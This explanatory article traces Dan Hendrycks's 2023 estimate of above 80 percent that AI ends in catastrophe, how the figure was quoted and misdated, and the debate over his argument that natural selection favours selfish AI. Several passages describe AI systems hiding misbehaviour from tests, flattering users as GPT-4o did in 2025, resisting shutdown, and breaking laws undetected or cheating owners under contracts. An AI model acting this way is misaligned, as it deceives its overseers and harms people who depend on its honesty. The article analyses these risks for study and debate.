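# Dan Hendrycks's 2023 estimate of AI doom above 80 percent, and how it was received

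## What Hendrycks said, and how the figure spread

Dan Hendrycks is an American machine learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco. In early 2023 he wrote that his p(doom), the probability he put on AI causing human extinction or something about as bad, was above 80 percent. He added that it had been about 20 percent two years earlier. Journalists, campaigners and Wikipedia's editors have repeated the higher number ever since, often without mentioning the earlier one.

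P(doom) is a subjective probability: it measures how strongly a person believes that something will happen. Nobody can get it by counting past cases, the way an insurer counts house fires. The usual way to give such a number a meaning is through bets. Someone who puts an event at 80 percent should think it fair to stake four dollars against one that the event will happen. That ratio is the odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so 80 percent is odds of 4 to 1. (With extinction the bet stays a thought experiment, since the winner could not collect.)

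The abbreviation p(doom) comes from the rationalist community, an online group interested in reasoning and forecasting. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used it first, in a 2009 comment on the forum LessWrong, and it became more widely known in 2023, after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. Its users have never agreed on one meaning. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, defines it in its *List of p(doom) values* broadly enough to cover any "very bad outcomes" of AI. Usually that means AI taking over from humanity, but PauseAI also counts a plague from an AI-designed weapon, social collapse after a cyberattack, and a nuclear war that AI sets off. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) still uses "doom" for several paths to catastrophe.

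Hendrycks co-founded CAIS in 2022, after earning a doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. According to TIME's 2023 profile *Dan Hendrycks*, he divides his time between AI safety research, drawing more people into that research, and warning policymakers and the public. CAIS is best known for a one-sentence statement from May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 500 prominent academics and industry leaders signed it.

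### The wording and its date

The fullest version of what Hendrycks wrote is in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The page quotes only two short sentences. In the first, Hendrycks writes, "[M]y p(doom) > 80%, but it has been lower in the past." In the second, he gives his figure from two years before as "~20%". The brackets around the M show that it was lowercase in the original, so either Hendrycks was typing without capitals, as people often do on social media, or the quotation starts mid-sentence.

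In these two sentences, Hendrycks did not specify the outcome, which could be everyone dying, most people dying, or humans permanently losing control while everybody survives. He also gave no time frame and no condition, such as someone first building AI that outperforms humans at everything. These omissions can change the number a lot. Suppose someone thinks superhuman AI would end in catastrophe with a probability of 85 percent, and gives even odds to anyone building it by 2050. Asked for a p(doom), that person could answer 85 percent, or about 43 percent for the period up to 2050. Other people on the same page were more careful. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave one probability for most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI, and another, more than twice as high, for humanity irreversibly spoiling its future in that time.

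The "greater than" sign sets only a minimum, so the estimate is consistent with both 81 percent (odds of about 4 to 1) and 99 percent (odds of 99 to 1).

The rise from 20 percent is the most informative part of the statement. It moves the odds from 1 to 4 up to at least 4 to 1, a factor of at least sixteen. Suppose Hendrycks meant the same thing by "doom" both times and changed his estimate only because he learned new facts. By Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence), those facts taken together would have to be at least sixteen times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that is not. People also change such estimates because they have reconsidered old arguments, or because they have started answering a different question without saying so. The surviving text of the statement doesn't include a reason for the change.

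Yudkowsky and Soares date the quotation to 2023. The figure was public by April of that year, when the economist Tyler Cowen cited "a probability of doom above 80%" in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a Marginal Revolution blog post about Hendrycks's paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), which had gone online on 28 March. Cowen also asked how solid a model ought to be before its author felt justified in "publicly announcing the > 80% figure". He gave only the number, not Hendrycks's wording, but he was almost certainly referring to the same statement, since the figure matches and both date from the same few months.

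That leaves a window from January to April 2023 for the estimate, and the best guess is the weeks around the paper's release. The starting point of 20 percent would then date from early 2021, well before ChatGPT. GPT-4 came out within the 2023 window, on 14 March, and it is unclear whether Hendrycks gave his number before or after seeing what that model could do.

The original statement has not been found, and its wording survives only second-hand. The clipped style, with mathematical signs in place of words, suggests a short post, probably on Twitter. The phrase about the estimate having been lower in the past sounds like a reply, perhaps to a complaint that people who worry about AI never change their minds, but this is a guess. Any question Hendrycks may have been answering is also missing. A question such as "what if nobody regulates this?" would have made his estimate conditional on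 AI going unregulated, a condition the surviving wording lacks.

### From a post to a table

For some months, the figure seems to have circulated only among people who already followed the subject. Then the press began covering p(doom) as a curiosity. On 7 December 2023, the business magazine Fast Company published *P(doom) is AI's latest apocalypse metric. Here's how to calculate your score* (2023). This guide for newcomers explained the term as a scale from zero to 100 and collected the scores of well-known people in the industry.

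Wikipedia's editors cite that article for Hendrycks's estimate and use the article's date as the date of the estimate. Their table of p(doom) values lists Hendrycks at ">80%" with the date 2023-12-07, about eight months after Cowen discussed the number in public. The footnote dates the same article 2023-07-12, so somebody has apparently swapped the day and the month. The table also dates the estimate of Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, to 12 July 2023, which may be the same error.

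The table dates the estimate to December 2023, eight months too late. A note adds that the figure was up from about 20 percent "2 years prior", which would put the low estimate at the end of 2021, but Hendrycks gave it for early 2021. The wrong date also puts the high estimate after the extinction statement of May 2023 and the founding that July of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which Hendrycks joined as safety adviser. He had announced the number before either event, but the table could easily lead a reader to suppose that one of them contributed to his pessimism.

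In March 2024, the British weekly The Spectator published an article by Sean Thomas that listed estimates from lowest to highest. Hendrycks is second to last, at ">80 per cent", just before Yudkowsky. Several of the labels match PauseAI's almost word for word. Both lists describe the writer Scott Alexander as a "Popular Internet blogger at Astral Codex Ten", and both explain one average as the "Mean from 44 AI safety researchers in 2021". Either Thomas took the list from PauseAI or both drew on a common source, so the article is not independent evidence of what Hendrycks said.

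PauseAI ranks people from the most to the least worried and includes everyday dangers for comparison. Hendrycks is between Yudkowsky and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI. Directly above him is Russian roulette with ten pulls of the trigger, which has a 1 − (5/6)^10, or about 84 percent, chance of death if the player spins the cylinder before each pull. So PauseAI places Hendrycks as though he had said 80 percent, although "above 80" could also put him well above Russian roulette. The organisation warns that people use different definitions and often leave out the time horizon. It adds explanatory remarks to a few entries, including that of its founder, Joep Meindertsma, but not to Hendrycks's, and it omits his earlier figure of 20 percent.

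The longest version of Hendrycks's statement is also one of the latest, on the website of a book published more than two years after he wrote it. Yudkowsky and Soares, who put it there, complain in a note under the quotations that Silicon Valley trades p(doom) numbers "a bit like baseball cards". Their more serious objection is that a single number hides the difference between two beliefs. One person may have a high p(doom) because they think the world cannot prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think it could but won't. If the public mistakes the second belief for the first, they argue, people may give up on a disaster that they could have stopped. Hendrycks's surviving words from 2023 don't show which belief was behind his number.

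### What Hendrycks has said since

TIME's profile comes closest to settling it. The Center for AI Safety lists the profile under 7 September 2023, about five months after Cowen's post. In it Hendrycks calls competitive pressure "the largest risk factor" and predicts that, without strong coordination between countries, militaries will be drawn into an international AI arms race. TIME paraphrases him as saying that such a race would have an 80 percent chance of resulting in a catastrophe that could kill all or most of humanity. This version of the figure specifies an outcome and a condition. It may also imply a time period, since Hendrycks expected to work for at most another twenty years, after which either his job would be automated or he and everyone else would be dead. Judging by the profile, he is among those who think the world could prevent the catastrophe.

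It is tempting to read the profile as a gloss on the earlier post, as if "above 80 percent" had meant "80 percent if there is an arms race" all along. The arithmetic is awkward. Let r be the probability of a race and d the probability of catastrophe without one. The overall probability of catastrophe is then

0.8 × r + d × (1 − r),

which is an average of 0.8 and d, weighted by how likely the race is. It can exceed 0.8 only if d does, in other words only if catastrophe is likelier without a race than with one. A man who thinks competition is the largest risk factor can hardly believe that. With a 90 percent chance of a race and a 30 percent chance of catastrophe otherwise, for example, the total comes to 75 percent.

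The two statements differ, perhaps because Hendrycks became slightly less pessimistic over the summer, because his "doom" in the spring included outcomes in which humans lose control but most of them live, or because he took an arms race for granted when he wrote the post. The gap is small enough that loose wording could explain it, especially since the September figure is a journalist's paraphrase and "could kill" is imprecise. The profile shows that he was still thinking in terms of 80 percent that autumn, but it does not restate his p(doom).

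Hendrycks may also have repeated or revised the number in *Is AI Evolving into an Existential Threat?*, a recorded conversation of about an hour with the writer Robert Wright in late 2023. The programme notes list a segment of just under three minutes called "Where Dan falls on the AI doomer spectrum".

By 2025 he was writing mostly about national security. That March he published "Superintelligence Strategy" with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. According to the summary on Hendrycks's home page, of which Longterm Wiki keeps a copy, destabilising advances in AI could raise the odds of war between great powers, and capable AI hackers and virologists could make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. The paper's best-known idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a name that alludes to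 the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Hendrycks explained the reasoning on a podcast of the legal publication Lawfare, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, by Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja (2025). He argued that a company whose AI does AI research as well as its best people could replace a couple of hundred researchers with a hundred thousand copies, each working around the clock and far faster than a human. Progress could then become explosive and end in superintelligence, which Hendrycks defines as AI vastly better than the world's experts at virtually every intellectual task. If the developers lost control of the process, everyone would be in danger, and if they kept control, their government might acquire weapons that would prevent a rival from striking back after a nuclear attack. A threatened state would therefore have good reason to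 sabotage the project, starting with cheap methods such as disabling the power plant that feeds the data centre. If every government knows this, none should expect to be able to rush to superintelligence without being sabotaged, and they can go on competing in robots, drones and chips. Hendrycks presented this as a description of where the world might end up, and said that he was not claiming China already thought this way.

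In that conversation, Hendrycks did not give his own probability that humans would lose control of such a process. He instead told Frazier that the three most-cited AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, all think it could happen. His own estimate can't be inferred from the strategy either, because someone who puts the risk at 20 percent has as good a reason to want a deterrent as someone who puts it at 80.

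Hendrycks gave an interview in about 2025 for the *Community Perspective* of AI2050, a research fellowship he holds. The interviewer reminded him that he had spoken of mass automation or human extinction within twenty years, and asked how likely these were. Hendrycks answered that mass automation by then was "more likely than not" and that humans probably would not have control over all influential AI systems. He also wondered whether handing the entire economy and all important decisions to AI would count as disempowerment. He gave no probability for extinction.

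No newer p(doom) from Hendrycks has come to light, nor has any comment from him on whether p(doom) is a useful measure. As of late 2026, Wikipedia's table still has his 2023 figure, though editors have updated some other people's rows with newer statements. The research group AI Impacts handles such numbers more cautiously in *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a list last changed in December 2023. For each entry, the group records exactly what the person was estimating and whether a more recent estimate is known, and in the introduction it asks readers to take the numbers as "glimpses of their thinking at that moment". Hendrycks is not on the list, but the advice applies to him too, since by his own account his estimate had at least quadrupled in two years.

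## The arguments Hendrycks was making in 2023

Hendrycks's short post gave a number without an argument, but he published his arguments about AI risk elsewhere in the same few months. In March 2023 he released "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans". He followed it with an essay on the same idea for TIME at the end of May and a survey of AI risks, written with two colleagues, in June. All three were for general readers, and all three argue that companies and governments would be safer if everyone slowed down, but that competition makes them speed up because each fears losing to the others.

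### Why AIs would evolve

The March paper relies on a general version of Darwin's theory that does not require genes or sexual reproduction. According to the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection operates wherever individuals differ, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example. Chrome drew users away from Internet Explorer with better features, and Microsoft later built its next browser on the same technology as Chrome.

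He argues that AI systems fit the pattern too. Companies and militaries want AI for different purposes, so they will adapt it in many ways. Developers build new systems from the code, data and methods of earlier ones, and they imitate their rivals' successes. Buyers keep what works and drop the rest. Opting out is hard, because a company that insists on human staff while its competitors automate will go out of business, like a clothing maker that kept using hand looms, and an army that waits for human decisions may lose to one that doesn't. Hendrycks concludes that selection among AIs is certain and that only its strength is in doubt. It will be strong if AIs change quickly, if there are many kinds of them, or if their owners compete hard.

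The mathematics behind this is the Price equation, which Hendrycks cites without writing it out. It gives the change in the average value of a trait from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

Here z is the trait, such as a system's readiness to break rules, w is the number of successors a system leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance term is positive when systems with more of the trait leave more successors. The other term measures how successors differ from their predecessors, including any repairs developers make.

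As an invented example, suppose one AI in a hundred is willing to break rules when it won't get caught, and such AIs leave 10 percent more copies per generation than honest ones. After fifty generations, they make up just over half the population. Hendrycks thinks AI generations could eventually pass in minutes, so fifty might not take long. But if developers find and repair more than one in eleven of the rule-breakers in every generation, the trait dies out. His argument therefore depends on developers repairing too few of them, and he gives two reasons why that would happen. An AI that hides its misbehaviour escapes repair, and a developer who repairs its AIs may end up with a less competitive product than a rival who doesn't.

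### Why selection would favour selfish systems

Lewontin's conditions don't specify which traits will spread. Hendrycks argues that selfish ones will, meaning behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. An AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "never break the law", so it will sometimes earn its owner more. An AI that is harder to switch off will last longer. Because people reward AIs for answers they believe to be true, an AI that agrees with their mistakes may do better than one that corrects them.

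Testing might not detect such systems. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and lowered emissions only while they ran. Hendrycks expects that a clever enough AI could likewise recognise a test, behave well until it has passed, and then pursue its own goals.

Hendrycks defines selfishness so broadly that it covers an AI that automates a task and leaves people jobless, even if the system has no concept of humans. Competition clearly rewards AIs like that, so the claim is easy to accept. But a catastrophe requires much worse behavior, such as systems deceiving their owners and resisting shutdown, and the spread of the harmless kind of selfishness is weak evidence that such behavior will spread too. *The selfish machine*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts Lewontin's conditions but disputes the whole inference from selection to selfishness.

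Evolution has also produced a good deal of cooperation, and Hendrycks spends much of the paper arguing that it wouldn't extend to humans. Animals and people return favours, but humans would soon have little to offer an AI that thinks a million times faster. Relatives help each other when the helper's loss, divided by the relative's gain, is smaller than their degree of relatedness. By that standard AIs would favour other AIs. (The paper states the condition backwards, but the conclusion still holds because AIs and humans have close to zero relatedness.) Groups of cooperators can outcompete groups of cheats, but a group of only AIs would outcompete one that included humans.

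Hendrycks also responds to the hope that very intelligent systems will reason their way to morality. He argues that this would protect humans only if moral truths exist, reason can find them, they happen to be good for humans, and AIs act on them. For example, a utilitarian AI, aiming for the greatest total happiness, might decide that humans take up too much space and energy and replace them with happier digital minds.

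The argument ends with humans as a "displaced, second-class species". That would be an existential catastrophe if permanent, but it doesn't require everyone to die. If Hendrycks had this outcome in mind when he wrote "doom", his figure covers far more than extinction.

### The chief executive's assistant

The TIME essay by Hendrycks (2023), *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, which the magazine printed on 12 June as *Survival of the Fittest*, gives the clearest account of how people would lose control to AI. In its scenario, a chief executive has an AI assistant draft emails and suggest purchases. It does this better than the staff, so it gets control of the inbox and then access to the bank accounts. At first the chief executive checks its work carefully. After months without an error, checking seems like a waste of time, and the AI gets more open-ended assignments, such as designing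 the next product, planning a marketing campaign, and finding security flaws in a competitor's computers. Businesses that restrict their AIs fall behind, and eventually all chief executives are in charge only in name.

Each promotion of the assistant in this story is reasonable, given its record and what competitors are doing. A chief executive who refused would lose the company to one who didn't. Eventually the company, or the power grid, would depend on the AI so much that switching it off would be too disruptive, even though the AI never rebelled.

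The best reason in Hendrycks's writing for a very high estimate is his argument that AI safety has to hold everywhere and keep holding. In an appendix to the March paper, he contrasts his view with older accounts in which a single AI in the leading laboratory turns on humanity because of a flaw in its training. One careful laboratory could remove that danger by getting the training right. On Hendrycks's account, a safe AI from one company doesn't end the danger, because less careful companies can still build more competitive ones.

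Governments face the same pressure with higher stakes. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a hypothetical case in which military leaders believe that giving their weapons more autonomy carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of superhuman AI, while holding back carries a 99 percent chance of losing a war. Leaders who think defeat would end their country may well accept the 10 percent risk. Through repeated choices like this, rational people could build up a total risk that none of them would accept all at once. If governments took sixteen independent gambles of this kind, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81 percent.

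### Four sources of risk

The June paper covers much more than evolution, dividing the causes of AI catastrophe into malicious use, the AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs.

Malicious use includes terrorism with engineered germs. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers took an AI for designing medicines and rewarded it for toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. Governments and companies can also misuse AI, and a regime that could watch everyone all the time might become impossible to overthrow.

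The AI race is the competition among companies and armies, and its long-run consequence is natural selection. The race could also end much sooner, in what the paper calls a flash war. In the stock market crash of May 2010, automated traders reacted to one another and wiped out a trillion dollars of share value in minutes. The market recovered quickly, but two automated armies that reacted to each other's false alarms might do irreversible damage.

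Organisational risks are accidents like those that destroyed the Chernobyl reactor and the space shuttle Challenger. An AI company with a weak safety culture might leak a dangerous system, lose it to thieves, or ignore warnings from its own staff. Rogue AIs are systems that escape human control without anyone intending it. They might pursue a badly specified goal to extremes, acquire new goals as they adapt, seek power because it helps with almost any goal, or pretend to be under control.

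Having several routes to disaster raises the total probability of doom by an amount that depends on how much the routes overlap. If each of the four sources had a 20 percent chance of ending in doom, the total would be 20 percent if all four disasters happened in the same possible futures, 59 percent (1 − 0.8^4) if they were independent, and 80 percent if no two could happen together. Four equal, independent sources would each need a probability of just over 33 percent to take the total past 80 percent.

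The sources of risk are probably not independent. An AI race tempts companies to neglect safety, which makes both accidents and rogue AIs more likely, and a terrorist attack could destabilise the societies that are supposed to control the other dangers. But the paper notes that some of its scenarios are incompatible with each other. It also counts catastrophes that could fall well short of doom. In its story about bioterrorism, for example, a virus kills millions of people, and the ending leaves open whether anyone contains it.

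Each route depends on several steps, which lowers the estimate. The natural selection argument needs AIs to become capable enough to replace people, selection to be strong, selfish systems to win, safety measures to fail, and the result to be a lasting disaster. To get above 80 percent by this route alone, Hendrycks would have to give the five steps an average probability of about 96 percent, each conditional on the steps before it. His wording in the March paper is more cautious. He writes that AIs "will likely be selfish", that natural selection "may be a dominant force", and that strong evolutionary pressure is "plausible".

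Hendrycks does none of this arithmetic himself. The March paper, which he kept revising until 18 July 2023, does not estimate the probability of doom. The June paper ranks the causes of an existential catastrophe, with a failure to coordinate and stop AI races as the most likely, but attaches no number to the ranking. A reader could accept every argument in both papers and put the probability at either 30 or 90 percent. Cowen was addressing this gap when he asked for a formal model on Marginal Revolution.

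### Remedies from a pessimist

Both papers also contain many proposals for reducing the danger, which seems odd for someone who put the chance of disaster at 80 percent or more. In March, Hendrycks grouped his proposals around the motivations of AIs, constraints inside them, and institutions around them. To give AIs better motivations, developers could train them to consult a "moral parliament", a simulated assembly in which delegates for rival ethical theories bargain and vote. For constraints, he suggested an artificial conscience (a separate module that blocks immoral actions before the AI takes them) and tools for inspecting an AI's internal workings for signs of deception.

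The boldest of the institutions is an "AI Leviathan", named after Thomas Hobbes's book on the state. It would be a coalition of AIs, with humans involved, strong enough to restrain any single AI that turns to force. Hendrycks also wants governments to cooperate internationally and to regulate AI as strictly as aviation, but before the first disasters happen. In June, Hendrycks and his colleagues added legal liability for developers, outside audits, better information security and public control of general-purpose AI.

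Hendrycks acknowledges that an AI might deceive itself and so pass an honesty test. He also concedes that the Leviathan would be useless against an AI stronger than all the others combined, and that its members might conspire against humans. He hopes that several imperfect defences will work together, like slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places.

Some of Hendrycks's remarks suggest that he thought people couldn't prevent the disaster. He expected evolutionary pressure to wear away at every barrier, and he quoted the biologist Leslie Orgel: "evolution is cleverer than you are". But most of the evidence suggests that he thought people could prevent it but probably wouldn't. The June paper calls the risks "serious but not insurmountable", and the TIME essay ends with the reminder that humans are still in command. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* compares competition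 over AI with traffic jams and with overfishing, which people have often failed to prevent even though they know how. In such problems, everyone would gain from restraint, but each person gains more from carrying on.

On this reading, the remedies and the figure are compatible. If the chance of doom were 95 percent without serious international coordination and 20 percent with it, the overall figure would exceed 80 percent whenever the chance of coordination was below one in five. A person who believed this would have good reason to publish proposals, because raising the chance of coordination from 10 to 30 percent would cut the risk of doom from about 88 percent to about 73 percent.

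### From 20 percent to above 80

None of this explains why Hendrycks's estimate rose so much. Based on his two figures, the odds rose at least sixteenfold. A sixteenfold rise is four doublings, so four independent pieces of evidence would be enough if each were twice as likely in a world headed for disaster as in one that isn't. The change looks less dramatic when spread over separate dangers. With four equal and independent sources of risk, the total goes from 20 to 80 percent if each source rises from about 5 to about 33 percent.

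As far as is known, Hendrycks has not explained why he became so much more worried between 2021 and 2023. Fox News' *Next generation arms race could cause 'extinction' event* quotes him as saying that the AI arms race is "part of the reason" for the risk of extinction. That helps explain why he was worried in 2023, but not why he was so much less worried in 2021, when companies and countries were already competing.

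He may have persuaded himself with the natural selection argument. The March paper cites web pages he consulted on 12 and 13 December 2022, so he was working on it before GPT-4 came out and probably before he posted his estimate. He writes in the paper that earlier work had struggled to give robust reasons why AIs would turn against human interests, and that his own approach takes the risk out of the realm of speculation. If he believed he had filled that gap, he could reasonably have raised his estimate a lot.

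Events may have done it instead. Hendrycks regarded races as the main danger, and ChatGPT's success in the winter of 2022–23 turned a competition among researchers into a public contest among some of the largest companies in the world. The June paper quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying "A race starts today" at the launch of the company's AI search engine in February 2023.

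Hendrycks may instead have come to expect powerful AI sooner, without changing his view of how dangerous it would be. If his p(doom) covered a limited period, such as his own lifetime, and he always gave powerful AI an 85 percent chance of ending in disaster, then raising his probability that someone would build it in that period from 24 to 95 percent would have raised his p(doom) from 20 to 81 percent.

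## Tyler Cowen's objections and other direct responses

Few direct replies to Hendrycks's paper are known, and most of them don't address his estimate. Cowen discussed both the paper and the estimate on Marginal Revolution within a week of the paper's release. By 4 April his post had drawn "a fair amount of discussion", according to New Savanna's *Can we make sense of AI Doom?* (2023).

Cowen calls Hendrycks "a serious person" but admits that he can't see why Hendrycks finds his own paper so convincing. He complains that it contains no formal model. He thinks it neglects the obvious facts that people will favour AIs that please them and can use contracts to give AIs an incentive to serve them. He also asks what standard of risk communication justified announcing a figure above 80 percent.

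Cowen assumes that the figure rests on the paper, but Hendrycks never said so, and the paper doesn't contain a probability of doom. A good objection to the paper's natural selection argument therefore weakens one possible reason for the estimate, but doesn't establish how much lower the estimate should be.

### A formal model

Cowen concedes that he has published many purely verbal arguments himself. He wants a model here because the conclusion is so extreme, and because biology and economics have many models that Hendrycks could have adapted. He is right that the paper lacks one. The Price equation and Lewontin's conditions don't show how strong selection will be or which traits it will favor.

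A small model shows what is missing. In the invented population described earlier, rule-breakers start at one in a hundred and have a 10 percent advantage in copying. Suppose people catch and remove half of the rule-breakers in the first generation, but the AIs get better at hiding, so the proportion caught shrinks by a tenth each generation. Rule-breakers fall to about one in 3,000 over seventeen generations, then recover and make up half the population by about the 110th generation.

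The result depends on whether the proportion caught levels off before it falls below the one in eleven needed to keep rule-breakers in check. A model like this would have shown Cowen that he and Hendrycks disagreed about whether people's ability to catch bad behaviour will keep up with AIs' ability to hide it. He couldn't have used it to judge whether 80 percent was reasonable, because nobody knows the real numbers.

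New Savanna pointed to another kind of model, a formula by the blogger Rohit Krishnan that multiplies nine factors to get the chance of "scary AI". If the factors are probabilities, they would have to average about 97.5 percent for the product to reach 80 percent. But a single chain of factors leaves out other routes to disaster and doesn't describe selection among AIs.

Cowen later put the same demand to Yudkowsky and others on the EconTalk podcast. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* invited people to bet on whether he would acknowledge such a model by 15 October 2023. One reader wondered how anyone could have modelled the danger that chimpanzees' descendants would pose to ground sloths, and tested that model against data. The two animals lived on different continents, and a sloth could have crushed a chimpanzee. This is a fair reply for people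 who expect one superhuman system to take over suddenly. It helps Hendrycks less, because he predicts a gradual change in a large population of AIs, which researchers could look for while it was happening.

### AIs that please people

Cowen argues that people select for pleasing AIs, citing as evidence that they already preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. He doubts that many will want ruthless ones, since most employers don't look for ruthlessness in their staff. But he limits the claim to the early days of AI and admits that the long-run effect is unclear.

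Hendrycks had received a similar objection a few days earlier. On 30 March, posting as Dan H (2023), he announced the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in *AI and Evolution*. Within seven hours, a commenter called EJT replied at length, pointing out that parents spread their own genes by caring for their children, yet care sincerely. In the same way, if people keep and copy the AIs that seem to care about them, sincere concern for humans could help an AI spread. Such an AI would be kind in the ordinary sense even though it was selfish in Hendrycks's technical sense. This is a serious problem for the paper, which concludes from selfishness in the technical sense that AIs will have little interest in human welfare.

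Cowen overstates his case when he writes that the idea that AIs will evolve to please people plays little if any role in the paper. Hendrycks's list of traits that could help an AI spread starts with being useful to its user, followed by *appearing* useful. The appendix counts charming or funny AIs as selfish because their users will object to anyone switching them off. Hendrycks can therefore accept Cowen's idea and still expect trouble.

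OpenAI encountered this difference in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger. OpenAI later said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Users in a trial had liked the new version, although some expert testers had felt something was slightly off. OpenAI withdrew it within days.

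The episode is evidence for Hendrycks's claim that rewarding what people like can produce something bad for them. It also partly supports Cowen, since users complained and the company reversed the change almost immediately. But flattery is easy to spot, whereas users would see nothing to complain about in an AI that behaved well whenever anyone was checking.

EJT replied that an AI would need patience, a talent for deception and an understanding of its own situation to fake concern, so people might weed out selfish AIs before they acquired all three. Hendrycks is less hopeful, because human societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without getting rid of them. Like the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, he attributes this to self-restraint. People with predatory inclinations hide them when they might be caught, and so pass them on.

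EJT also thought that AIs might inspect one another's source code, which would let generous AIs recognise each other and exclude selfish ones. Groups of generous AIs could then outcompete the rest. This argument seems weaker, since you can learn little about a neural network's motives from its code. The motives depend on billions of numbers that are very hard to interpret. AIs that are generous to each other also need not be generous to humans.

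### Breeding and blind selection

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich give the fullest answer to the paper in *The selfish machine*, an article for *Philosophical Studies*. They develop Cowen's remark about pleasing people into a theory of domestication. Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, so they apply to dog breeding as much as to life in the wild. Yet breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of defining natural selection to include breeding, then drawing conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody is choosing.

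They think AI is still domesticated, as dogs are, because people decide which systems to build, release and discard. Their example is that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself. The comparison gets weaker as companies use existing models to do more of the work of building new ones.

The final version of Hendrycks's paper, from July 2023, has an appendix that reads like a reply to this kind of criticism, although it mentions neither Cowen nor EJT. Hendrycks argues there that people who seem to be in control mostly choose what competition forces them to choose. For example, a breeder who must sell the fastest dog or go bankrupt isn't free to breed for gentleness. In his view, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection".

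Boudry and Friederich respond that competition doesn't have to work against safety. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust and governments enforce strict rules. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer over the decades. Companies compete to provide whatever customers and regulators reward, and it is not yet clear what those groups will reward in AI. They admit that regulating AI may be harder, because engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, whereas a general-purpose AI could fail in ways nobody has thought of. Aviation is also an easy case because passengers themselves die in crashes, whereas an AI that makes money for its owner by harming strangers would not lose customers in the same way.

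On deception, Boudry and Friederich say that Hendrycks's argument may be circular, because an AI must already be selfish to have selfish motives to hide. This objection isn't strong, since training could produce a slightly selfish AI by accident and selection could then amplify its selfishness. Their better point is that selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and correcting it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

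They do accept a conditional version of Hendrycks's conclusion, that the danger to humans would be grave if AIs "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing time. They leave aside the separate argument that an AI with almost any goal has reason to preserve itself and gain power. So even if they are right about evolution, a reader could keep a high p(doom) for other reasons.

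Hendrycks doesn't seem to have softened his position. In lecture slides that Stanford's Digital Economy Lab put online in April 2024, he claims that natural selection "will dominate the selection of the most influential AIs". The supporting premise on the next slide keeps the paper's more cautious wording.

### Contracts with an AI

Cowen's other suggestion comes from the economics of employment. An owner (the principal) who can't watch a worker (the agent) can still set pay so that the worker gains by working hard. Suppose a project yields 100 if an AI works on it and 40 if it shirks, and that working takes effort or computing time worth 20 to the AI. If the owner pays a flat wage of 25, the AI nets 5 if it works and 25 if it shirks, so it shirks, and the owner gets 15.

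The owner does better by selling the AI the whole project for 75. The AI then gets 100 − 75 − 20 = 5 if it works and 40 − 75 = −35 if it shirks, so it works, and the owner gets 75. Economists call this a first-best result, meaning it is as good as if the owner could watch everything the AI did.

Cowen notes that this depends on the AI being neutral about risk. If the project might fail through bad luck, a cautious AI won't pay 75 for it, so the owner has to bear some of the risk by taking a share of the proceeds instead of a fixed price. In this example the AI still works as long as it keeps more than a third of the output, which fits Cowen's view that cautious AIs would shirk too much but still do a fair amount of work. He adds that if they did nothing useful, people would stop investing in them and selection would remove them.

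All this assumes that the AI wants the payment and can't just take the output. Suppose it can do the work and then try to keep the full 100 without paying. If it succeeds it gains 80, and if it fails it loses 20 in wasted effort. Cheating then has the higher expected payoff whenever the chance of success is above 25 percent. A fine of 100 for failed attempts raises that threshold to 62.5 percent, but only if someone can collect the fine. Contracts between people work because courts and police are stronger than either party, and Hendrycks worries that eventually nobody will be stronger than the AIs.

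Contracts also don't protect outsiders. If the AI could raise the output from 100 to 120 by breaking the law undetected, it would keep 25 instead of 5, and the owner could charge 95 next time. Both the AI and the owner would be happy with this. The AI in Hendrycks's argument, which avoids getting caught rather than avoiding crime, could therefore honor its contract in full.

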